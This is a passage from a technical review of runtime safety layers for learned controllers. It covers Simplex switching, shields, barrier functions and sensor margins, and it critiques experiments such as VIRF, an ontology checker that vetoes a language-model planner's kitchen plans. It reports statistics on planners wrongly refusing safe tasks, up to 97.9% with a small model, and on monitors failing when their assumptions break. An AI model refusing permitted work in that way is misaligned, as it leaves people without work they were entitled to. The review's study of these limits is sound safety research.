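While the valve closes, V rises by at most 2 m³ a minute and c falls by 1 a minute, so the sum never increases. If a tank starts in the set, the layer can therefore keep it there by closing the valve. With the valve open, the set extends to 94 m³. The layer's threshold is 92 m³ because the volume can rise by 2 m³ before the next check.

Let F(x, a, w) be the state that follows x under action a and disturbance w. A safe invariant set S contains only states within the limits, and every state x in S has at least one available action a that keeps F(x, a, w) in S for every disturbance w. The layer allows a recommendation only if it meets this condition, and otherwise uses an action that does. A system that starts in S is therefore still in S after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. The proof doesn't cover a system that starts outside S.

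The largest possible set of this kind is the viability kernel. Hobbs and colleagues work it out for a car approaching a wall. If the car can brake at 1 m/s², it can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2d, where v is its speed in m/s and d is its distance from the wall in metres. At 3 m/s and 2 m away, the car hasn't hit the wall yet but can't stop in time.

For complicated systems, engineers usually have to use a smaller set than the kernel and accept some false blocks. They can define the set with a formula in advance, or test each state as it arises by simulating the fallback. With simulation, a state counts as safe if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as "parked". Hobbs and colleagues note that a simulation tests only sampled instants, so it does not strictly prove that the system stays within the limits between them. Finer time steps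 or tighter limits can address this.

### The Simplex architecture, step by step

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller with a verified baseline controller. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, use the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the baseline can keep the plant safe. In a typical version, each control cycle runs as follows:

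1. The unverified controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts every state that the command could lead to by the next check.
3. If all of those states are in the recoverable region, the module passes the command to the plant.
4. If any of them is outside, the module gives control to the baseline.
5. When a return condition holds, the module gives control back.

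The test in step 3 determines the switching condition. For the storage tank, the baseline is to close the valve and keep it closed, and the recoverable region is V + 2c ≤ 100. The module switches when the valve is open and the level is above 92 m³.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to return control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the switching condition no longer holds. If consumers draw the tank down from 94 to 92 m³, the scheduler opens the valve again, the next check closes it, and the repeated cycling eventually wears out the valve. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a level below 80 m³ or a reset by an operator.

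In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues used PVS, an interactive theorem prover, to prove that the whole system is safe if three claims hold. The first is that the system starts in a suitable state. The second is that the unverified controller can't cause a violation between two checks, and that the baseline can still take over if the monitored condition fails. The third is that the baseline, once it has taken over, keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

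In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other and the baseline moves one of them sideways. They must stay a distance D apart, each flies at up to V, the sideways acceleration is A, and the monitor samples at least every τ seconds. The learned controller may continue only while the gap between them exceeds

```
D + 2V × (τ + √(2D/A))
```

The square root is the time needed to move D metres sideways. With invented values of D = 50 m, V = 20 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 1 s, the sideways move takes 5 s and the switching distance is 290 m. As with the tank, the formula multiplies the worst rate of approach by the sum of the sampling delay and the time needed to react. An extra second between samples adds 40 m to the switching distance.

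Returning control requires a fourth claim, that the baseline gives it back only when the monitored condition holds again. Slagel and colleagues also provide a rule for proving that at least one run of the system regains this condition, which is weaker than proving that every run does. A proof of safety therefore doesn't guarantee that the drone will resume its delivery.

Maderbacher and colleagues object that many papers on Simplex assume a verified baseline and a correct switching condition. If nobody verifies the baseline, the guarantees no longer hold. Verification can also be too pessimistic, because approximation errors build up and shrink the recoverable region. Their adaptive version tries to enlarge this region during operation. After refusing a command, it analyses the state that the command would have led to. If the baseline is provably safe from there, the system adds that state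 to the region and won't interfere next time. If not, it searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the known region. False blocks can become less frequent with use, and each enlargement is still proved safe.

### Black-box, barrier-certificate and neural versions

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for a verified baseline. In their black-box version, the baseline proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's command. The decision module checks whether running the sequence, then repeating its final command forever, keeps the plant safe. If so, the module stores the sequence and applies the first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, it applies the next command from the most recent sequence that passed.

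At the storage tank, the proposed sequence might always be "fill for one minute, then close":

| Level at check | Predicted highest level | Result | Command applied |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 90 m³ | 98 m³ | accepted | fill |
| 92 m³ | 100 m³ | accepted | fill |
| 94 m³ | 102 m³ | rejected | close, from the sequence stored at 92 m³ |

The valve closes at the right time even though nobody calculated the 92 m³ threshold in advance. The proof is by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the module replaces it only with another safe sequence. The baseline can be a neural network that is often wrong, because its mistakes only lead to rejections.

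A module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The learned controller stays in charge throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to recover and the baseline and decision module are both optimal. Optimality is a demanding condition because the baseline must find a safe sequence whenever one exists. A real baseline will miss some safe sequences, and each miss can cause the module to block a command unnecessarily.

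Engineers can also derive the switching condition from a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is non-negative in a safe region and provably can't become negative while the baseline is in control. For the tank, h = 100 − V − 2c works. It never falls while the valve closes, and it falls by at most 2 during a minute of filling, so the module should switch when h is below 2. With the valve open, that again means a level above 92 m³. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* automates this step by using a Taylor expansion to approximate how the certificate changes over time. The method also works when engineers have only an approximate model of the plant, provided they know a bound on its error.

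Neural versions of Simplex use the refusals to retrain the learned controller while the plant is running. Retraining can make switches rarer, but the safety proof doesn't depend on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) consider a similar option, in which the learner is punished each time a separate component, the shield, replaces an unsafe action. They point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay active after training.

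### A shield as a game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues call this component a shield and compute it before the system goes into operation. They combine a safety specification with an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do, to form a game. In this game, the controller picks actions and the environment opposes it in any way the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state. The states from which it can always win form the winning region, which is a safe invariant set.

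The storage tank gives a small example. Suppose the level can be any even number of cubic metres. In each minute with the valve not yet shut, the environment either raises the level by 2 m³ or keeps it constant, as when consumers draw off as much as enters. The controller can order the valve to close only while it is open, and the closing then takes three minutes. To find the winning region, a program repeatedly removes the states from which the environment can force an overflow:

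| Level | Valve open | Closing, 2 min left | Closing, 1 min left | Shut |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m³ | removed, round 1 | removed, round 1 | removed, round 1 | kept |
| 98 m³ | removed, round 2 | removed, round 2 | kept | kept |
| 96 m³ | removed, round 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| 94 m³ | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 92 m³ | kept | kept | kept | kept |

In round 1, the program removes every state at 100 m³ with water still entering, because the tank can overflow in the next minute. In round 2, it removes 98 m³ with the valve open, because the level can reach 100 m³ with water still entering whether or not the controller starts closing the valve, and those states are already gone. In round 3, it removes 96 m³ with the valve open for the same reason. At 94 m³, the controller can start closing the valve and reach 96 m³ with 2 minutes left before the valve is shut, a state that is still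 in the table. Round 4 removes nothing, so the computation stops.

The shield then permits an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region. It permits another minute of filling at 92 m³ but not at 94 m³, because from 94 m³ the tank could reach 96 m³ with the valve open.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar tank, which holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second, and it flows out at up to 1 litre a second. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow and no outflow would add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. It also makes sure the valve opens before the tank can run dry. The game has 602 states.

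They prove that the shield is correct and interferes as little as possible, both relative to the abstraction. In the example above, another minute of filling at 94 m³ would be harmless if consumers drew off as much water as entered. The shield blocks it anyway because the abstraction also allows the level to rise. A more precise abstraction could avoid this false block, but a different shield built from the same abstraction couldn't.

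The proof also doesn't cover cases where the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, because the controller then wins the game automatically. For instance, if 3 m³ entered the tank in one minute, the game would count as won whatever happened next. The shield could still give sensible commands after that, but they would not be guaranteed to be safe.

This method is hard to apply to large plants because each added component multiplies the number of states. The table has 20 states for one tank, so 12 such tanks have 20¹² combinations, or about 4 quadrillion. If the tanks don't affect one another, engineers can build a small shield for each one instead. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) also models safety requirements in parts, and reports that this works in environments a hundred times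 larger than other model-based methods can handle.

### Barrier functions and the nearest safe action

A game works with a list of states and actions. Speeds, forces and steering angles vary continuously, and for these, control engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state x that is at least zero exactly on the safe set. The usual model of the system is

```
dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u
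```

where u is the command, f describes how the state changes without a command, and g describes the effect of the command. The layer accepts u if

```
L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0
```

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the rate with no command, and L_g h is how much each unit of the command u changes that rate. Engineers choose α, an increasing function that is zero at zero. Far inside the safe set, α(h) is large and h is allowed to fall quickly, but α(h) shrinks to zero at the edge, where h cannot fall at all.

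To find the permitted command closest to the one that the learned controller wants, the layer solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program:

```
minimise    ‖u − u_desired‖²
subject to  L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0
```

This gives an exact form to the adjustment described earlier. For the car approaching a wall, Hobbs and colleagues use a barrier function equivalent to h = 2d − v². If u is the acceleration, between −1 and 1 m/s², the condition becomes −2v(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0. With α(h) = h and a speed of 2 m/s, it gives:

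| Distance to wall | h | Permitted acceleration |
|---:|---:|---|
| 6 m | 8 | anything up to 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 4 | 0 or less |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² only |

If the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at 4 m, the layer reduces it to 0. A Simplex system would allow it and brake fully at the last moment. In a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, the barrier method intervened more gradually than switching, but kept slightly further from the limit. Engineers can change that balance by choosing α.

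The hard part is finding h. The distance d doesn't work, because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition doesn't depend on the command. The function must also account for the limits of the brakes. In every state of the safe set, the car must be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition, or the optimisation has no solution. With h = 2d − v², full braking always satisfies the condition while the car is moving forwards.

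### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans ahead at every step instead of searching for a large safe set. It looks for a short sequence of commands, the first of which is as close as possible to the recommendation. The predicted states must stay within the limits, and the last one must be in a small set known to be safe. The filter applies the first command and plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the previous one, much like black-box Simplex.

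Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that must stay at least half a kilometre from another. A state counts as safe if the planner finds a path from it to an orbit the spacecraft can follow safely without thrust. Looking further ahead lets the spacecraft use more of the available space, but takes more computing time and makes the prediction more sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

### Margins for inaccurate readings

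All the calculations so far assume that the layer knows the true state. If the tank's gauge is accurate to 1.5 m³, a reading of 92 m³ may mean 93.5 m³, and the tank could overflow by 1.5 m³. The threshold for the reading therefore falls to 90.5 m³. For a tank of capacity C with maximum inflow q and gauge error of at most e,

```
threshold = C − q × (check interval + closing time) − e
          = 100 − 2 × (1 + 3) − 1.5
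          = 90.5 m³
```

The price is more false blocks. If the gauge happens to be exact, the layer refuses safe filling between 90.5 and 92 m³.

More generally, if an error of one unit in the state changes h by at most L, and the estimate is off by at most e, then h(estimate) ≥ L × e guarantees that h is non-negative in the true state. The necessary margin may depend on the state. Suppose the car's sensors are accurate to 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s. The true value of h = 2d − v² can then be up to 1.84 below its estimate at an estimated speed of 2 m/s, and up to 5.04 below it at 10 m/s.

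If the layer also simulates a fallback, it needs a margin at each point of the simulated path. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) subtracts such a margin from the barrier function. If the estimated state passes the stricter test, the true state is in the safe set. The method also accounts for actuator limits.

A margin of this kind does not protect against a stuck gauge, because the formula needs a bound on the error and a stuck gauge's error is limited only by the size of the tank. If the gauge sticks at 60 m³ while the tank fills at 2 m³ a minute, the tank is full after 20 minutes and the error has reached 40 m³. A larger margin would prevent this only if it kept the valve shut at a reading of 60 m³, or at 10 m³ if the gauge had stuck there instead.

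Detecting this fault requires evidence other than the gauge's own readings. Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitors that look for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, but a gauge stuck at 60 m³ that still reports every minute would pass both tests. A flow meter could expose the fault, since the level can't stay constant while 2 m³ a minute flows in and nothing flows out. A float switch near the top could also expose it, if the switch doesn't share the gauge's wiring or power supply.

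### When no action is safe for every possible state

Uncertainty about the tank's level makes the layer more restrictive, but a safe action is always available, because closing the valve prevents an overflow whether the level is 60 or 90 m³. Other systems have no action that is safe across the full range of possible states.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give a simple example in which the state x must stay between −1 and 1 and drifts away from the centre by itself: dx/dt = x + u. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the barrier condition is

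```
1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0
```

Suppose the estimate is x = 0. If the error is at most 0.5, doing nothing (u = 0) satisfies the condition in every possible state. If the error can be 0.8, the true state might be 0.8 or −0.8. The first requires u ≤ −0.575 and the second requires u ≥ 0.575, so no command satisfies both. At this estimate, no command can satisfy the condition in every possible state once the error can exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58. A vehicle that might be near either edge of a narrow bridge has the same problem, because steering away from one edge means steering towards the other.

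The same researchers show that a layer can lead a system into such a situation while obeying the barrier condition at every step. In their simulation of a two-dimensional system with errors of up to 0.5 in each coordinate, paths from several starting points reached a region with no safe command, even though the controller had chosen a safe command whenever one existed. To prevent this, they add a second barrier that keeps the system where a command always pushes h in a known direction. The second barrier may need a third, and so on. They prove that the construction works for certain systems with a single command of unlimited size, but real actuators have limits. The remaining safe set is also smaller than the original.

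*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) provides a less strict guarantee. It requires the left side of the barrier condition to exceed zero by an amount that grows with the effect of the command on h, since a wrong estimate causes harm through a wrong command. For small errors, the original safe set remains invariant. For larger ones, only an enlarged set does, so the system may exceed its limits by a bounded amount. This is acceptable if the official limit is well short of the physical one, as with a fill line drawn below the rim of a tank, but not if the two are the same, as when a car's limit is the wall itself. Engineers can design the controller without knowing the size of the error, but they need it to calculate how far the system might exceed the limit.

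Researchers are also extending the methods to learned estimates and cameras. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) starts from the same requirement, that the condition must hold in the true state even though the controller has only an estimate of it. Shields can handle uncertainty by tracking every state the system might be in. If the storage tank might hold 92 or 94 m³ with its valve open, the shield blocks further filling because it would be unsafe at 94 m³. Carr and colleagues build shields for such partially observed systems, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses models whose probabilities are known only to within a range. A range estimated from test images may not hold in fog or at night.

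### Five assumptions behind the proofs

The methods choose actions differently, but their proofs rely on the same assumptions about the real plant. The table shows what happens to the storage tank, with its threshold of 90.5 m³, when these assumptions fail one at a time. In every row except the third, the gauge reads 1.5 m³ too low, an error the threshold allows for, so the true level is 92 m³ at the last check that permits filling.

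| Assumption | Example of a failure | Highest level |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct model | The worn valve takes 5 minutes to close | 104 m³ |
| Bounded disturbance | A pressure surge raises the inflow to 2.5 m³ a minute | 102 m³ |
| Bounded sensor error | The gauge reads 4 m³ too low | 102.5 m³ |
| Working fallback | The valve jams open | no limit until the supply stops |
| Timely execution | The layer misses one check | 102 m³ |

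Mehmood and colleagues regard the need for an accurate model as acceptable, since traditional control theory needs one too. That is fair as a comparison between methods, but somebody still has to measure how long the valve takes to close, and measure it again as the valve wears. Errors in the inflow matter more than errors in the gauge reading. An extra 0.5 m³ a minute for four minutes takes up 2 m³ of the safety margin, whereas a gauge error of 0.5 m³ takes up only 0.5 m³.

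The safety proof for Black-box Simplex holds even if the software that plans the fallback is wrong, but the proof assumes that the valve closes on command. Its stored sequence protects against a slow calculation only if the decision module keeps running. The barrier condition has a stricter timing requirement, because its basic proof assumes that the layer updates the command continuously.

A layer can sometimes detect that an assumption has failed. If a flow meter shows an inflow of 2.5 m³ a minute, the layer can lower the threshold to 88.5 m³ from then on. But if the surge starts just after a check, when the true level is 92 m³, the level reaches 94.5 m³ by the next check. Another 7.5 m³ enters while the valve closes, and the tank overflows even though the layer has corrected its model.

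## Experiments with ontology checks on learned planners

Every proof about a constraint layer starts from rules and facts that somebody has supplied. Only experiments can show how often those rules have gaps, and what a learned planner does after a veto. Much research combines ontologies with machine learning. *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (Ghidalia, Bertaux and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 128 studies from searches up to February 2022. Such research often has a purpose other than vetoing a planner's recommendations. For instance, *Knowledge-driven Artificial Intelligence in Steelmaking* (Beden, 2023) combined experts' rules with a learned classifier to help steelworkers make decisions.

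In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an ontology that can block a planner's actions. In their system, VIRF (Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework), a language model plans household tasks in a simulated kitchen. A reasoner called Pellet checks each plan against an OWL 2 ontology. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives a report of what went wrong and tries again.

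### How VIRF checks a plan

VIRF works through the plan on a copy of the recorded facts. After each step, it updates the copy with the effects that the action should have. Pellet then tests whether anything in the kitchen has become a member of an unsafe class, such as this one (slightly simplified):

```
UnsafeMicrowaveUsage ≡ Microwave ⊓ ∃hasState.On ⊓ ∃contains.(∃hasMaterial.Metal)
```

The symbol ≡ means that the classes on either side have the same members. In one example, the planner has to heat a pot and writes a seven-step plan that ends with putting the pot in the microwave, closing the door and turning the microwave on. The ABox doesn't record what the pot is made of, but the TBox has an axiom that all pots are metal. The first six steps pass. After the seventh, Pellet derives that the microwave belongs to the unsafe class, and VIRF rejects the plan.

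This test is nearly the same as the consistency check on tank 7. If an engineer declared the unsafe class empty, any microwave that Pellet placed in it would cause a contradiction. The consistency check is slightly stronger. If the records showed that one of two running microwaves contained a fork, but not which one, declaring the class empty would cause a contradiction even though Pellet couldn't prove that either microwave in particular was unsafe.

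The check has three possible outcomes:

- *Safe*: the plan goes ahead.
- *Unsafe*: the planner receives the number of the failed step, the rule, the facts that triggered it and a suggested correction. It must then write a new plan or abort. In an example with soup, it pours the soup from a metal pot into a glass bowl.
- *Unknown*: VIRF asks the user for the missing information, adds the answer to its records and checks again.

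After a fixed number of rounds without a safe plan, VIRF rejects the task.

It isn't clear how the checker arrives at "unknown". Wu and colleagues' detailed pseudocode returns only "safe" or "unsafe". One of their rules forbids running a microwave that contains an object of unknown material, but Pellet can apply it only if the perception software has recorded the material as "unknown". Under the open-world assumption, an object with no recorded material would not trigger the rule.

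VIRF takes 1 to 2 seconds to check one step of a plan, and it checks the steps in parallel. Wu and colleagues intend it for tasks in which a robot has time to plan before it moves, not for motor control.

### Drafting 92 axioms in two days

The ontology has 114 axioms. Nine are core axioms about actions, 13 are hand-written common-sense rules, and 92 come from about 40 documents on kitchen safety. For those 92, a search tool found relevant passages, and Google's Gemini 2.5 drafted axioms from them, citing the sentences it used. Software then matched the terms to the ontology's vocabulary and tested whether the draft contradicted the existing axioms. An expert made the final decision.

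Three experts reviewed 124 draft axioms in two working days, at about three and a half minutes per draft. They accepted 63 without changes, corrected 29 and rejected 32. In a typical correction, they narrowed a rule about liquids to cover only flammable liquids. Some of the rejected drafts described hazards that the source didn't support.

A learned model drafted these rules, but they are fixed by the time VIRF checks a plan. The weak point is the quality of the review. The acceptance rate shows how often the experts agreed with the drafts, not how often the approved axioms are right, and Wu and colleagues don't report an independent check of the 92 axioms. An axiom can also match its source and still be too broad. For example, one axiom, in the simplified form they print, classifies a knife as dangerous once it has touched both raw meat and a vegetable, even if somebody washed it in between.

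### Results on 210 kitchen tasks

The main test used 210 tasks in 28 kitchens from SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe household tasks for the AI2-THOR simulator. Wu and colleagues first repaired or removed instructions that mentioned absent objects. They also relabelled some tasks as unsafe, such as microwaving a whole potato, which can burst.

The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 as the planner. A hazardous plan is a final plan with at least one unsafe action. All figures are percentages.

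| Setup | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not rejected | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 32.7 | 16.5 |
| Planner reasoning step by step | 9.8 | 59.1 | 35.4 | 14.4 |
| Planner with rules in its prompt | 0.9 | 70.5 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with rules in the prompt | 1.2 | 67.0 | 12.4 | 22.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with one report after a failure | 0.0 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
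| VIRF without explanations | 0.0 | 63.4 | 15.9 | 33.0 |
| VIRF | 0.0 | 77.3 | 12.1 | 20.2 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because both versions had the same rules and scene facts. When VIRF reported only that a plan was invalid, the planner gave up on a third of the safe tasks. With a full report, it gave up on a fifth, and its completion rate was 14 percentage points higher. A constraint layer can become more useful without becoming more permissive. But the full report also contains a suggested correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from the correction.

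Most of the reduction in hazardous plans didn't require a veto. Wu and colleagues translated the whole ontology into ordinary sentences and added them to the planner's prompt, which reduced hazardous plans from 11.9% to 0.9%. The test is too small to support their claim that the remaining 0.9% proves a planner needs active verification. Even if all 210 tasks had led to a plan, a system with a true hazard rate of 1.4% would have about a 5% chance of producing no hazardous plans. Some tasks ended in a refusal, so the uncertainty is larger. A better argument for a veto is that it still works if the planner doesn't follow its prompt.

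The gain in completed tasks is also hard to interpret. VIRF's planner worked from scene facts that a person had checked, while the planners with rules in their prompts didn't have those facts. In addition, some of the rules concern the simulator rather than safety. One reports an error if the robot tries to slice something while already holding the knife, because AI2-THOR doesn't allow that. A planner with this information will complete more tasks whether or not it is safer.

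The other setup with no hazardous plans also relied on the ontology. For each task that the step-by-step planner had got wrong, VIRF's checker produced one report and the planner tried once more. This setup completed almost as many tasks as the full loop and made fewer refusal errors of both kinds. However, the retries included safe tasks that the planner had wrongly refused, and outside a test nobody would know which refusals were wrong. Nothing checked the second plan either, so the design does not guarantee the 0% rate of hazardous plans observed in the test.

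VIRF's most visible drawback is that it refuses safe tasks. If completion and wrongful refusal are both percentages of the safe tasks, VIRF failed to complete 22.7% of them, including 20.2% that it wrongly refused. Some of its rules seem likely to cause false blocks. One forbids any mug or cup in a microwave because it may have metal parts, and another flags any kettle on a stove burner. But the planner alone also refused 16.5% of safe tasks, so the ontology can't be responsible for all of VIRF's refusals.

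### What happened when axioms were missing

Wu and colleagues also ran VIRF with parts of its ontology removed. VIRF-RAG kept only the axioms drafted from retrieved documents (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), and VIRF-Manual kept only the hand-written ones.

| Rules available | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not rejected | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
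| None (planner alone) | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| 92 from documents (VIRF-RAG) | 11.0% | 57.8% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Hand-written (VIRF-Manual) | 1.0% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Both (VIRF) | 0.0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

The 92 axioms made almost no difference by themselves, while a much smaller set of hand-written rules removed most of the hazards. The size of the smaller set is uncertain. One appendix gives 13 hand-written rules plus the nine action axioms. Another has a "complete list" that is supposed to have 30 entries but has 23. The first nine entries concern actions and the other 14 concern situations, so the list probably combines the two groups, with a counting error. If so, VIRF-Manual probably had the action axioms and VIRF-RAG didn't.

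This would explain much of the gap. The first four rules on the list forbid throwing, dropping, breaking and dirtying things. Wu and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that simple actions, mainly these four, caused about 45% of its hazardous situations. Safety leaflets rarely state rules that everybody takes for granted, such as not throwing crockery, so a method that drafts rules from such documents can easily miss them.

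The simulator couldn't test many of the hazards that the documents cover. Of the 92 axioms, 26 concern food contamination or dangerous chemicals, but AI2-THOR has no raw meat or children, and it can't make a bottle of bleach look different from a bottle of water. The axioms may therefore still be useful in a real kitchen, despite the 11.0% result. That result does show that the number of axioms is a poor guide to the protection they give, which depends on whether they cover the mistakes the planner makes.

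The close match between the hand-written rules and the benchmark also weakens the main result. Wu and colleagues state that the rules are general and not fitted to the test, but some are oddly specific, such as a ban on running a coffee machine with a tomato in it. The same team wrote the rules and corrected the tasks. Testing the ontology on hazards devised by people who hadn't seen it would give a better estimate of what it misses.

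Surprisingly, the table shows that adding the 92 axioms to the hand-written rules reduced the share of safe tasks refused from 23.7% to 20.2%. In description logic, adding axioms can't cancel a conclusion, so for any given plan they can only add vetoes. The planner must therefore have behaved differently, perhaps because it received more helpful reports or by chance. The table has no error bars, so it's hard to tell which.

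Wu and colleagues used three generated pictures to illustrate hazards that the simulator couldn't show. In one, bottles of ammonia and bleach stand beside a dirty sink, and the instruction is to scrub it with the available cleaners. On its own, the planner proposed pouring from both bottles, but VIRF refused the task. The other two scenes show a child using a knife and a pan of hot oil beside a glass of water. The plans for those two scenes are labelled "expected", so they are illustrations rather than measurements.

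The bleach example also shows a problem with rules about situations. The axiom applies whenever ammonia is near bleach, whatever the robot is doing. VIRF checks the kitchen after every step, so as the procedure is written, the first step of any plan would fail, even if the plan was to move the bottles apart. The robot starts in a forbidden state, and the layer blocks the steps that would correct it. A rule against pouring both cleaners into the same sink would not have this effect.

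### Hazards that got past the checker

VIRF produced no hazardous plans with Gemini 2.5, but it failed to reject 12.1% of the unsafe tasks. A planner can accept a task it should have declined and still avoid dangerous actions. For example, an instruction to microwave a whole potato counts as unsafe. A planner that slices the potato first has failed to reject the task, but its plan may be harmless.

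Wu and colleagues don't say how many of the 12.1% were of this kind, or who or what decided whether a final plan was hazardous. If the scoring missed a danger that the ontology also missed, the task would count as not rejected and the plan as safe.

With Qwen-72B, a smaller language model and a weaker planner, VIRF reduced hazardous plans from 11.0% to 1.3%. Wu and colleagues don't explain why some remained. Their algorithm either returns a plan that the checker has marked safe or rejects the task, so unless the software departed from the algorithm, the checker must have approved these hazardous plans. An axiom may have been missing, a scene fact may have been wrong, or VIRF may have mispredicted an action's effect.

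Whatever the cause, a gap like this probably also existed when Gemini was the planner, but Gemini's plans didn't expose it. The 0% result therefore applies to Gemini and the checker together. Replacing the planner doesn't affect the proof that a vetoed plan breaks a rule, but it can change how many hazards get past the checker.

The Qwen-72B results also show why completion and refusal rates have to be read together. Without rules or reports, the model refused no safe tasks but completed at most 36% of tasks. With the rules in its prompt, it completed up to 40.5% and refused 15.5% of the safe tasks. With one report after a failure, it completed 42.0% and refused none. With VIRF, it completed the most tasks, 47.6%, but also refused the most safe ones, 30.1%. An even smaller model, Qwen-7B, could not use the reports at all. With VIRF, it again produced no hazardous plans, but it refused 97.9%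 of the safe tasks and completed none.

### From verified facts to camera images

All these results depend on scene facts that a person had verified. For each kitchen, Wu and colleagues took three to five views, extracted facts from each with a vision-language model, merged them with a script and had an expert correct the remaining errors. They did this to test the reasoning separately from perception, but a robot in a real kitchen would not have an expert to correct the facts it extracts.

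In a separate test of perception on 30 scenes, the software had an F1 score of 76.3%, compared with 35.8% for an alternative that used a conventional object detector for the first stage. F1 combines the share of reported object labels that are correct with the share of real objects that the software finds. The score covers only the names of objects, but the safety rules also depend on what an object is made of, whether it is hot and what it contains.

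Wu and colleagues don't report results for the 210 tasks using facts taken directly from images, so the hazard rate of the whole system is unknown and could be much higher than 0%. A rule against pouring water into hot oil, for example, might need three facts: that an object is a pan, that it contains oil and that the oil is hot. If the software gets each fact right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the rule may not apply when it should.

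A small noise test examined what happens when the facts are wrong. It covered three scenes:

| Scene | Error introduced | What a checker can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Heating food in a microwave | A plate is both plastic and metallic | A contradiction |
| Cleaning | The contents of a spray bottle are marked "unknown" | An explicit gap |
| Slicing a tomato | The knife is missing from the records | A plan that needs an absent object |

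VIRF produced no hazardous plan in any of the repeated trials. It asked the user about the first two errors. For the missing knife, the paper's text describes a rejection and the results table lists a question, but either response is safe.

None of the three scenes included a wrong label that was consistent with everything else. If the records had listed a metal plate only as plastic, VIRF would have found no contradiction and no "unknown" to act on. It would have treated the plate as plastic, just as the layer at the water works would accept acid recorded as water. The test also removed a tool rather than a hazard. A plan to slice a tomato fails without a knife, but a plan to clean a sink can still go ahead if the software overlooks the bleach.

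Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems, warning that a single overlooked chemical bottle could keep the checker from detecting the danger, and that a vision model may confuse glass with clear plastic, which tolerates much less heat. The noise test therefore supports only the conclusion that VIRF responds safely to a few errors that are visible in its records. The study did not measure its response to errors that are not visible there, which are more dangerous.

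### Constraints on aircraft simulations

An experiment in engineering software also measured the effect of removing symbolic rules. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system their company, MSBAI, built to automate technical work such as simulating airflow around aircraft. Learned models propose settings, and a rules engine checks every consequential action before it runs. Depending on the severity of the violation, the engine can block the action, lower its priority, use a fallback or refer the decision to a person.

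The engine uses rules containing types, units and numerical ranges instead of OWL. Where several rules interact, it uses an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The engine can therefore compare quantities directly, which OWL 2 cannot do.

To simulate airflow, the software first divides the space around the aircraft into a grid of cells. The cells must be especially small in the boundary layer, the thin layer of air that the surface slows down. On 312 aircraft surfaces, the full system scored 98% for capturing this layer and the system without the symbolic constraints scored 85%, averaged over three repetitions. Grosvenor and colleagues take these figures from their earlier paper, which used an older program to generate the grids.

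Removing the constraints lowered the score by 13 points, while removing two of the learned components lowered it by 23 and 18 points respectively, so the constraints helped, but less than the learned parts. The score measures compliance with an engineering requirement, not accidents, since a poor grid wastes computing time but doesn't injure anyone. It also doesn't measure how many usable settings the rules blocked. The result is most similar to VIRF's gain in completed tasks, because in both cases the rules helped a learned system do its job.

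Grosvenor and colleagues also report that their workflow raised the share of simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%, over 100 cases. That comparison tests the whole workflow, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the rules alone. They would like to extend the approach to small nuclear reactors, where the engine would reject a control command if the predicted fuel temperature exceeded its limit. This is only a design so far, and the grid experiment doesn't show how well it would work.

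### A proposal for robots that fasten screws

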